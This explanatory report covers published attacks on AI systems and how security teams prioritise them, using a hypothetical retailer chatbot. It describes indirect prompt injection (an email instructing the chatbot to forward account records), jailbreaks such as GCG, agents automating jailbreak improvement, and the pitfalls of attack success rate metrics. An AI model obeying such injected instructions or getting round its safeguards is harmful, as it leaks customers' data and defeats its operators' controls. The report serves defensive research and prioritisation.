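# Published AI attack findings and how defenders set priorities

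## What counts as an attack finding, and what defenders have to decide

An attack finding is a public demonstration that someone can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail or misbehave. Findings appear in research papers, blog posts, security advisories and bug bounty reports, which outsiders file for a reward. Researchers publish far more findings than any defender can address, and only a few are publicly known to have been used by real attackers. Each company that makes or uses AI still has to decide which to deal with first. It is an open question whether the volume of published findings helps or misleads the people making that decision.

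For example, an imaginary online retailer runs a support chatbot on a language model it rents from an AI company. The chatbot reads messages sent to the retailer's support address, looks up orders and account records, and sends replies without a person checking them.

### Ways to attack an AI system

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any measure that blocks misuse, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, access limits or monitoring. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a whole class of forbidden requests, while a narrower one works for only one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, gives the universal example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text from the early days of ChatGPT that users could add to almost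 any request.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads while working for someone else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent (an AI system that takes actions) carrying it out, and an outside source that the agent consults. If a support worker asks the chatbot to clear the inbox and one message contains an instruction to forward account records to a stranger, the chatbot may send them, even though the worker asked for nothing wrong and the stranger has no authority over it. This is possible because the chatbot has permission to send email. Microsoft (2026) notes that an injection against a summarizer can bias an output, while one against an agent can trigger an action.

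*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US government taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), gives standard definitions of three older terms. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model misclassify it. For example, changes to a stop sign can lead a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. If the retailer uses a model to assess photos of damaged goods, an attacker might get a refund with a doctored photo.

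Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker controls part of the data a model learns from. The retailer would face this risk if it trained its chatbot further on old support tickets, since any customer could have written some of them.

Model extraction means working out a model's internal design or its parameters, the numbers set during training. The AI company has more to lose from this than the retailer, because someone could use the result to copy the company's product.

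### From finding to incident

People often talk as if a published finding implied a vulnerable product, and a vulnerable product implied victims. Each step can fail.

A finding holds under a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It often comes with an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which someone judged the attack to have worked. Under other assumptions, the result may not apply. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that in typical demonstrations of indirect prompt injection, researchers assumed the system would fetch the attacker's text. Some stocked the document collection with a single malicious text, and others had the user ask specifically about the latest email. Such tests show what happens once the system has read the text, but not whether it would read it. That gap is serious for an assistant that searches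 millions of documents, but matters little for the retailer, because its chatbot reads every incoming message.

A vulnerability is a weakness in an actual system. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines it as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. It also distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of that product. For example, a flaw in Windows 10 does no harm on a server without the configuration the flaw depends on. Similarly, the model that the retailer rents may be open to injection, but an injection would do little harm through another company's chatbot that is built on the same model and can't send anything or look anything up.

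The definition leaves a grey zone for AI. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) gave the example of people who wear sunglasses in front of a face recognition system in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of a 2022 expert workshop. The system performs worse, but few would call that an attack. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prefer the broader term "flaw" in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting system. The term also covers failures that involve no malicious actor.

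An exploit is the code or, with a language model, sometimes the plain English text that makes use of a vulnerability. A working exploit can exist without any known victim, as in the well-documented case of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's assistant 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an attacker could extract sensitive information from a user's connected Microsoft services. They reported the weakness to Microsoft in January 2025, according to the software developer Willison (2025), and the fix was out by the time the news broke in June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported. Exploiting a weakness in the wild means using it against a real target for purposes other than testing.

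A case from August 2025 more closely resembles the retailer's situation. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how the security firm Zenity built a replica of a customer service agent by the consultancy McKinsey, connected it to a test database, and got it to give up complete customer records. No real records leaked, and Microsoft later confirmed that the injection no longer worked. Zenity, which sells security for such agents, also warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar attacks, a count of possible targets rather than victims.

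Criminals were stealing customer data from Salesforce systems in the same period without attacking an AI agent. Mitchell reports that they posed as human resources or IT staff to Workday employees, and that in a breach at Google they got administrators to install a counterfeit Salesforce tool. These two thefts don't show that AI attacks are a minor threat, because they don't give a base rate, meaning how often something happens in a stated population over a stated period. A fair comparison would also need the number of companies that had an AI agent connected to their customer records that summer, and so could have lost data that way.

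Definitions of "incident" also differ. CERT/CC includes attempted violations of a security policy, while Longpre and colleagues reserve the word for real-world events that have resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. A malicious email that the retailer's chatbot reads and ignores is an incident only under CERT/CC's definition, so counts made honestly under the two definitions can differ widely.

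*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that the non-profit research organization MITRE still updates, tries to keep these stages apart. It grades each technique against AI as Feasible (shown in research), Demonstrated (shown on a realistic system) or Realized (used by real attackers). MITRE has since added a filter that lets users sort emerging threats from mature ones. A technique needs only one real use to be graded Realized, so the grade doesn't show how often attackers use it. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes the catalogue's case studies, also marks some as incidents. In one, from September 2025, a thief used the software supply chain to steal emails from users of a connector between AI agents and the mail service Postmark.

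### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a weakness would be if someone used it. Risk combines severity with the chance that someone uses the weakness against a given system. One definition of risk in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is the net negative impact of exercising a vulnerability, "considering both the probability and the impact".

Suppose a leak of the retailer's customer file would cost $500,000 and has a 2 percent chance of happening this year, while a run of fraudulent refunds would cost $50,000 and has a 40 percent chance. The leak is ten times as severe, but the refund fraud has twice the expected loss, $20,000 against $10,000.

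Software security has separate tools for these ideas. CVE is the public numbering system for known software vulnerabilities, and each entry is also called a CVE. CVSS is the standard formula for rating a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". EPSS is a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. KEV is the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. SSVC is a decision tree that turns facts about a vulnerability and its setting into an action rather than a score.

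EchoLeak has a CVE number, so most of these figures exist for it, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) collects them. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (Critical), while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (High). Microsoft judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and do some damage to data integrity, and the database's staff judged that it could do neither. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in its SSVC assessment. In November 2026, EchoLeak's EPSS score was about 7 percent, higher than the scores of about 94 percent of scored CVEs.

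None of those numbers measures the risk to a particular customer. Microsoft hosts Copilot and fixed the flaw on its side, so customers have nothing to patch and their remaining risk from this flaw should be close to zero. A score can also be high because information is missing, since NVD assumes the worst case and assigns a 10 when a vendor publishes no details.

For jailbreaks, capability gain also matters. This is what an attack gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that yields only information a search engine could find provides very little gain, however reliably it works.

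### Limited hours

Attacks on AI systems are different from flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, though the two are easily confused. If an AI tool discovers a hole in the retailer's web shop, that is not an attack finding in the sense used here, because nobody has attacked the chatbot. The hole still matters to the chatbot's defenders, because AI-assisted discovery has enlarged the backlog of software vulnerabilities, and the same security team handles those and the chatbot's flaws. Musser and colleagues argued in 2023 that the many easily exploited flaws in ordinary software should not distract anyone from acting on AI flaws. That is reasonable advice, but the team has to follow it without additional staff.

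Defenders have to prioritize because staff hours are limited. Say the retailer has two people who can each work on this for twenty hours a week. If it takes four hours to read a finding and check it against the chatbot, ten findings fill the week before anyone has fixed anything. Poor reports make the time shortage worse. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the location. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

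What a defender can do in those hours depends on whether it is a developer or an operator. A developer trains and offers a model, while an operator, such as the retailer, builds it into a product or workplace. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) matches the similar British terms, developer and system operator, to "provider" and "deployer" in the EU's AI Act. The match is not exact. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* also counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so the retailer would be both if it retrained its chatbot on those old tickets.

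According to CNAS, a developer that learns of a jailbreak can patch it, rework its safeguards more broadly, restrict access to users with a verified identity or cut off public access. Anthropic cut off access to its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after a US export control order. Such measures can affect every customer at once, including those doing nothing wrong. Stricter safeguards block some harmless requests. Retraining can be expensive, and Musser and colleagues warned that it can degrade performance on ordinary inputs. They expected that developers and operators who cannot fully remove a weakness would often leave the system online and try to limit the damage.

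The retailer cannot retrain a model it rents, but it can change what the chatbot can access and do. Willison sees the danger in systems that combine access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out, and he had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. The retailer's chatbot has all three features. Without involving the developer, the retailer could limit how data gets out by letting the chatbot write only to the address on a customer's account, or by having a person approve any reply that contains account data.

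### Three claims to test

The suspicion that published findings mislead defenders contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

One possibility is that the share of each kind of attack in published research differs from its share in real use. Evidence for this would be a kind of attack that is common in published research but rare in records of real misuse, or a common real attack that few researchers write about. Similar shares in both would be evidence against it. Musser and colleagues reported in 2023 that attacks on AI had mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari (2026) found planted instructions across live web pages, some of them aimed at customer-support agents. Others were meant to protect a site's content or detect AI bots, so anyone counting attacks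 must decide whether a site owner's notice to a bot is an attack.

Missing records are harder to interpret, because undetected attacks leave no record and neither do attacks that a timely fix prevented. If Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before any criminal knew of it, the lack of victims counts in favour of the researchers who found it. Publication may also change what attackers do. MITRE lists searching published research on AI vulnerabilities as a separate attacker technique, though it grades the technique Demonstrated, not Realized.

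Whether defenders follow the published mix of attacks is a separate question. If test suites, budgets and fixes shift soon after a burst of papers, with no change in real attacks, that would support the claim that they do. Teams that act only after incidents, or that work from their own logs, would be evidence against it. Timing alone is not enough to show that papers drive defensive work, because the spread of agents that can send email might prompt both. The public record may also make defenders seem more influenced by publication than they are. CERT/CC notes that operators can often fix a misconfiguration immediately without public disclosure, whereas the fix for a published finding tends to be announced.

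Testing the last claim, that following the published mix hurts defenders more than it helps them, requires a comparison with what they would otherwise have done in the same hours. The claim would gain support if a team spent months on attacks nobody used while thieves got in through a weakness it had put off fixing. Evidence against it would be fixes that later stopped real attempts, or a defence built in response to one paper that also blocks unpublished attacks. Restricting where the retailer's chatbot may send mail is a similarly broad defence, since it limits the damage however an attacker words the injection. If enough of the work that papers prompt takes as little effort and applies as widely, defenders could benefit overall even if the attacks they prioritised were very unrepresentative.

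## Why more attacks than defences are published

Researchers, reviewers, bug bounty programmes and security companies determine which attack findings are published, and the retailer's security team has no say. Most of those groups gain more from a new attack than from a new defence. Zhang's position paper *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (May 2026) measured the resulting imbalance.

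### Zhang's count

Zhang started with 16 systematization papers, which are long reviews that organise the existing research on a topic, and manually sorted the works they cite. A work counted as an attack if its main contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness. It counted as a defence if it mainly prevented, detected, reduced or ruled out such exploitation. Zhang left out surveys, datasets, benchmarks and papers with no dominant side. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 1,162 papers, of which 644 were attacks and 518 were defences, a ratio of 1.24 attacks per defence.

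The balance varies a lot with where the papers appeared. Security venues had 189 attacks and 90 defences, a ratio of 2.10, while AI venues had 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. Zhang also gives ratios for single conferences:

| Conference | Field | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
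| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | AI in general | 0.71 |

AI venues are nearly balanced overall, but vision conferences lean heavily towards attacks, which Zhang attributes to the long influence of research on adversarial examples, while general machine learning conferences lean slightly towards defences. Some of the extreme figures probably rest on very few papers. ECCV's ratio of exactly 17 attacks per defence suggests that only one or two of its defences were counted.

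Zhang then added 21 broader surveys on subjects such as deepfakes, model theft and language models. The 15 with a usable ratio averaged 2.15 attacks per defence, ranging from 0.31 to 5.13.

### How sturdy the count is

The overall imbalance is modest to begin with, since 1.24 to 1 means that 45 percent of the papers were defences. It is also sensitive to the choice of reviews. Adding up the figures for each review in Zhang's appendix, without merging duplicates, gives 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.40 to 1. One review, on attacks by people who can only send queries to a system, accounts for 172 of those attacks and only 5 of the defences. Leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out a review of certified robustness instead, with 19 attacks and 162 defences, raises it to 1.92. (Certified robustness means a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the output.)

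This happens because many of the reviews set out to cover either attacks or defences. Zhang points out that the five most attack-heavy reviews each cover a class of attack, while most of the defence-heavy ones cover a method of protection. A review of a class of attack would cite few papers on defences, however many existed.

Hand labelling adds some uncertainty. Zhang counts tools that hide people from facial recognition as attacks, because they defeat the recognition system, but someone trying to avoid surveillance would call them a defence. Swapping the labels for the review of these tools lowers the ratio of attacks to defences from 1.40 to 1.26. Also dropping the review with 172 attacks would make the numbers of attacks and defences almost equal. Zhang doesn't report whether a second person would have sorted the papers the same way.

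The average of 2.15 for the broader surveys is too high for a different reason. Suppose one survey cites five attacks for every defence and another cites five defences for every attack. Their ratios are 5 and 0.2, which average 2.6, even though the two surveys together could cite as many attacks as defences. Pooling the papers in the 15 surveys avoids this problem and gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1.

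All of these figures are based on what reviewers cited, which may differ from what researchers published. Reviews take years to write and publish, so they include few recent papers. Zhang found that attacks began to outnumber defences in about 2016 and that the gap was widest in 2021, but attributes the narrowing after 2022 to this delay. The count is therefore weak evidence about chatbots and agents, the systems the retailer has to worry about.

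### Counts for language models and agents

Newer reviews cover those systems, but they differ on the balance between attacks and defences. For *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for work on jailbreaks up to August 2026 and found 271 candidate attacks and 88 candidate defences. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant work, 116 attacks and 63 defences remained, and the ratio of attacks to defences fell from about 3.1 to 1.8. Some of the initial gap may come from their search terms, because several of them, such as "tool poisoning" and "memory injection", are names of attacks.

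Two reviews of agent security list more defences than attacks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) covers 128 papers and lists 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists 284 attacks and 452 safeguards from 98 sources, counting individual techniques rather than papers. It also lists 660 pairings in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of these pairings, and only 32 of the 278 showed strong coverage. Agent security therefore seems to be short of defences that someone has tested and found to work, more than of proposed defences.

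*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts attack papers by year. They used a language model to extract attacks from papers in a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems. The database had 45 papers with attacks on language models in use from 2023, 194 from 2024 and 365 from 2025. It already had 259 from the first half of 2026, although the paper came out in May. Jailbreaks appeared in 712 of the papers and prompt injection, the more pressing danger for the retailer, in 192.

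Spread over a full half-year, 259 papers is about ten a week, enough to fill all the time the retailer's two employees have. The true number is probably higher, since Iyer and colleagues looked up the 26 relevant attack papers in another survey's references and found only 8 in Promptfoo's database. Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria for including papers, so some of the growth could come from more thorough collecting.

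### One success against many tests

Publishing a defence takes more evidence than publishing an attack. A researcher only has to show that one system fails under one set of conditions to publish an attack, but has to show that a defence works on several models, against attackers who adapt to it, and without making the system slow or useless. If a defence has a 90 percent chance of withstanding each of ten unrelated kinds of attack, its chance of withstanding all ten is only about 35 percent, and a reviewer who knows of one that works can reject the paper.

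Zhang gives an example from federated learning, in which several parties train a model together by sharing updates instead of their data. Some attacks reconstruct private data from the updates, and they often work best when an update comes from a single training example. A researcher can publish an attack that works under that condition, but a defence also has to hold up in more realistic settings.

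A surprising failure makes a clear story for an attack paper, and a later fix doesn't make the discovery wrong, but a defence paper can lose most of its value as soon as someone breaks the defence. This difference affects both authors and reviewers.

There are good reasons to hold defences to a high standard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods they adapted to each one. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The team's attack success rate was above 90 percent for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The team assumed attackers had plenty of computing power and did not measure how much effort each defence took to break, so some of the broken defences might still stop a casual attacker. Even so, the result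 is a strong argument against calls for fewer attacks and more defences. A defence that nobody has seriously attacked may offer little protection, and a retailer that bought it would be worse off than one that knew it had no protection.

Language models also make good defences harder to build. Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. (Jie Zhang is not the Zhang who made the count.) In earlier work on image classifiers, researchers agreed to study only tiny changes to each pixel, and within that limit they could sometimes prove that a defence held. Text has no such agreed limit. A jailbreak can be any input, and people disagree about which outputs are harmful.

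Defences also tend to be published later than attacks. In 2017, researchers introduced the first backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in a model during training. The first countermeasures followed in 2018. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, found very few defence papers before 2020 and a marked rise from 2021. This supports the argument that a young field needs attacks first, because defenders can't protect a system against an unknown weakness.

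Zhang accepts that argument for new areas, but not for adversarial examples or membership inference (working out whether a model was trained on a particular record), which researchers have studied for years. Zhang also objects that the gap widened as the field grew, when it should have narrowed. That objection is weaker than it looks, because Zhang measures the gap as a number of papers rather than a percentage. If attacks always outnumbered defences by 20 percent, the gap would grow from 2 papers to 20 as the yearly number of defences rose from 10 to 100.

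### New targets and cheaper attacks

Every new model gives researchers something else to attack, and showing that an old technique works on it can be enough for a paper. Zhang cites a review that reported a surge in membership inference papers after the release of the GPT models. Researchers working on a defence have to show again that it works on each new model. Rando and colleagues point out that developers also update their closed models without announcing it, so the model that the retailer rents may no longer be the one tested in the paper.

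AI has made attacks easier to produce. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 published attack methods and had them write, test and improve new ones without human help. The agents' best method got past an OpenAI safety filter on 80 percent of harmful requests they had not seen before, compared with less than 50 percent for the best published method. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse when they started without the full collection.

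These attacks need access to a model's internal workings, so a criminal could not run them directly against the closed model behind a typical chatbot. But the experiment shows that much of the routine work of improving attacks can now be automated. Developers can also use this kind of automation to test their own safeguards before release, and *Claudini* recommends it as the minimum test for any new defence.

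### Defences that stay private

Part of the imbalance comes from what companies choose to disclose. Developers have good reason to keep their safeguards secret, because the details could help attackers and competitors, while outside researchers who break those safeguards have good reason to publish. The published record would therefore look short of defences even if companies had plenty of them. Zhang quotes a review of model theft from phones and other devices in which the reviewers were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of threat, but notes that this doesn't prove there were none.

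Some attacks also go unpublished. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) warns that published attacks may be a biased sample, because sophisticated attackers may never disclose their successes. Since some attacks and some defences are missing from the record, nobody can tell from the number of papers whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

More defence papers might not help much if the main obstacle is deploying defences. Zhang takes this possibility seriously and describes attacks that copy a model by measuring physical signals from the chip it runs on. A laboratory can carry out such an attack with ordinary equipment, but stopping it may require new hardware. Software defences have practical drawbacks too. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which covers 274 papers, found that no single defence did well on robustness, cost, coverage and scale together, and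 that stronger protection consistently took more time and computing. The retailer may know of a suitable defence but reject it because customers would wait too long for a reply.

### Bounties and vendors

In July 2026, OpenAI raised its bounty for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards, from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme is private, and OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes. OpenAI's separate *Safety Bug Bounty* covers problems that may not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities, such as outside text that reliably takes over a user's agent. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI may also pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

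These conditions make bounties more selective than academic publishing. A bounty hunter has little reason to work on a jailbreak that unlocks one harmless answer, or on a general weakness that nobody knows how to fix. But bounties still pay people to break safeguards rather than invent better ones. Reports to a private programme may also never become public, so bounties can lead to more discoveries without adding as much to the number of published attacks.

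Security companies have a commercial motive as well. Zenity's demonstration on a replica of McKinsey's agent, for example, also advertised the protection Zenity sells. That is a reason to check the test conditions, though not to dismiss the result. Company researchers can also earn public credit by having a weakness registered as a CVE.

None of these rewards depends on whether a criminal would want to use the attack. A thief who can trick an employee over the phone doesn't need a new technique, but a researcher who wants to publish usually does. This makes it plausible that published attacks differ from the ones in real use.

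### The case against another jailbreak paper

Some researchers think their own field publishes too many attacks of the wrong kind. Javier Rando, who co-wrote the position paper on the lack of progress, makes this argument in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025). He compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark on which teams competed for years to raise their scores.

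Rando doesn't object to jailbreak research as such. The first papers showed that rewording a request can get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse, and later ones showed that software could find jailbreaks automatically. An important example was GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. The strings it finds often work on other models too. Since then, in his view, most papers have taken a known weakness and raised the success rate by a few points, often by putting a harmful request inside another fictional story.

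He contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a software flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. After the first well-known paper on exploiting them, researchers did not write hundreds more about slight variations. The contributions that mattered were defences and fundamentally new exploits.

He judges a new project by whether it will reveal a previously unknown vulnerability that helps people understand how security fails, or only exploit a known one more effectively. A worthwhile paper should attack a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, using requests it is supposed to refuse. It should not add another role-play scenario, another encoding or a small change that gets around a recent patch. It can also examine new kinds of systems, such as agents or models that take images as well as text.

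The figures from Iyer and colleagues give this argument some support. Of the 6,366 mentions of attacks they found, only about 18 percent were of attacks introduced in the same paper. The figure was 11 percent for methods of generating attacks automatically, where competition over success rates is most direct. GCG alone appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) similarly observes that researchers often present jailbreaks as lightweight variants of a prompt or program.

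But 18 percent is not the share of papers with something new in them, because most papers mention many older attacks for comparison. The papers average about 1.4 new attacks each. An attack that is new in this sense can still exploit an old weakness, so we can't tell from these figures how many papers would pass Rando's test.

Colleagues told Rando that incremental work is valuable because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought those people would do more good on less crowded problems. Incremental work is a reasonable trade-off for a university, but a student's practice paper takes the retailer as long to check as any other paper.

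Rando notes that researchers still test defences with the original GCG and ignore its slightly better successors, which he takes as a sign that the successors added little. But the results in *Claudini* suggest that this habit can make a defence look safer than it is, since better-tuned versions of known methods succeeded far more often. Nasr and colleagues also used no fundamentally new attack. They adapted existing ideas and used more computing power, and most of the defences failed. Their paper still passes Rando's test because it targeted defences that supposedly worked, so an attack's target may matter more than its originality.

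A defender needs to judge an attack by whether it threatens their own systems rather than by whether it is original. If a new fictional story got the retailer's chatbot to reveal customer records, the retailer would have to act on it, even though no conference should accept the paper. The retailer could ignore an original attack on face recognition, because it doesn't use that technology. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers should state whether they are studying a real-world vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding. If papers did this, a team with forty hours a week could start with the ones about real products and leave the scientific ones until it had time.

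## What a reported attack success rate does and does not show

When the retailer's team picks a paper about a system like its own, the first number it sees will usually be an attack success rate. Say the paper reports that malicious emails got a support chatbot to reveal account data 87 percent of the time. Before acting on that figure, the team needs to know what access the attacker had, exactly what the researchers attacked, how many tries they allowed and who judged the results. It also needs to know whether the attacker got anything useful and what resources the attack required, which a success rate often leaves out.

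### The attacker's access

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and, in most cases, see the outputs. The AI company keeps the parameters of the retailer's model private, so a white-box attack threatens the chatbot only if it also works on models the attacker can't inspect, as GCG's strings often do.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work on AI in industry what access outsiders had to their AI systems. About 33 percent let outsiders send queries and see the results, but not access the model or its training data. Another 25 percent gave outsiders no access to any of these. Only 8 percent had a public model, and 7 percent had public training data.

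Research papers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would usually have in practice. In 13 of 16 papers on data poisoning, the attacker altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data. From their survey, Grosse and colleagues estimated that fewer than 11 percent of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it. In 8 of 11 papers on black-box adversarial examples, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 5 percent of respondents had a query limit in that range. This second gap is smaller than it looks, because another 16 percent had no limit, and an attack that needs 500 queries also works on their systems. Grosse and colleagues concluded that every kind of attack they covered was possible against some real systems, but that researchers often gave the attacker more access than was realistic.

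The survey answers date from April to July 2023, before companies commonly connected agents to their email. The researchers also did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey covers few businesses like the retailer. The retailer's chatbot is more exposed than most of the systems in the survey, because anyone can write to the support address as often as they like.

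### What the researchers attacked

Many jailbreak studies use small models with public parameters, which researchers can run on their own machines. Such tests leave out the filters that a company can put around a model it offers online.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested deployed systems instead. They compared the flagship models of four companies in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley. The tests covered five fields of threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one field.

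First, the team sent the requests without any jailbreak. Anthropic's system rejected every request to Claude Fable 5 before the model produced any text. Google's system rejected at least 97 percent of the biology requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less than 3 percent of the requests in each other field. When the team added jailbreaks, it found universal ones for Gemini in every field except biology. Grok 4.5 showed the same pattern. Much of the resistance to jailbreaks therefore probably came from the filters, although the team didn't test the models without them.

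Deployment can also add weaknesses. Timm and colleagues sent ordinary chat messages and gave the models no tools, so a good place on the leaderboard is little evidence that the retailer's chatbot would ignore instructions in an email.

Results can also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before its successor, Grok 4.5. An expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older model and none for the newer one, while the numbers in the other fields stayed about the same or rose.

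### How many tries the attacker gets

Suppose each malicious email has a 2 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 87 percent. A paper could correctly report either 2 percent or 87 percent as the attack's success rate. In general, if a single try works with probability p, at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

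Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because it usually means the share of the attacker's goals that succeeded within however many tries the researchers allowed, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. For example, Huang and colleagues reported 89 percent for their own method and 31 percent for GCG, but their method could draw on 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one. Even a method that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

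Sometimes repeating an unmodified request works nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, the best reached 88 percent on the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others stayed below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a paper that allows many tries should show that its attack succeeds more often than repeating the unmodified request.

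The formula holds only if every request has the same chance of working. Suppose instead that the 2 percent is an average over 100 requests, two of which always work and 98 of which never do. After a hundred tries at each, the success rate would still be 2 percent. With an average of 2 percent per try, the rate after 100 tries can therefore be anything from 2 to 87 percent. A reader can't convert a per-try rate into a rate after many tries without knowing how the successes are spread across requests.

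The right rate for the retailer to use depends on the damage. If one leaked customer file does most of the harm, the 87 percent matters, because the thief has to succeed only once. If each success costs the retailer a $50 refund, the 2 percent is more useful, and the expected loss is about $100 for every hundred emails. Sending a hundred similar emails would also give the retailer many chances to notice the attack.

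Trying different versions of an attack has much the same effect as repeating it. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 versions of an attack that puts requests into code, using 100 harmful requests and the small open model Mistral-7B. The best version worked on 81 percent of the requests and the average version on 16 percent, but every request got through in at least one version. Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three figures. The 81 percent figure applies to an attacker who already knows the best version, the 16 percent figure to one who picks a version at random, and the 100 percent figure to one who has time to try them all. Trying all 36 versions also means making 36 attempts, so repetition alone may explain part of the last figure.

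Unequal numbers of tries can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, first gave one attack up to 25 answers per request and another attack only one, and the first won by 64 percent to 32. When they allowed both at most five answers, it lost by 16 percent to 66. (The change also gave the losing attack fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.)

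A model's average score across several attacks can hide differences just as large. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests, Grok 4's overall jailbreak score was 73 out of 100, but it scored 99.7 for resisting requests in code and only 23 against an attack that keeps rewriting its request based on the model's answers.

### Who judged success

Researchers with thousands of answers to check usually use software to judge them. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and compared three automatic judges. The first counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that followed written scoring instructions. For attacks that translate requests into less common languages, the three judges gave success rates of 96.0, 62.7 and 2.7 percent.

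The researchers found a likely reason when they read a sample of the answers. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they read only translated the request back into English. The first judge counted these answers as successes because they contained no refusal, even though they were of no use to an attacker.

A reader can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every published rate, because no judge was always the strictest. For an attack that uses a fictional story, the classifier labeled no attempts successful, while the language model labeled 37 percent successful.

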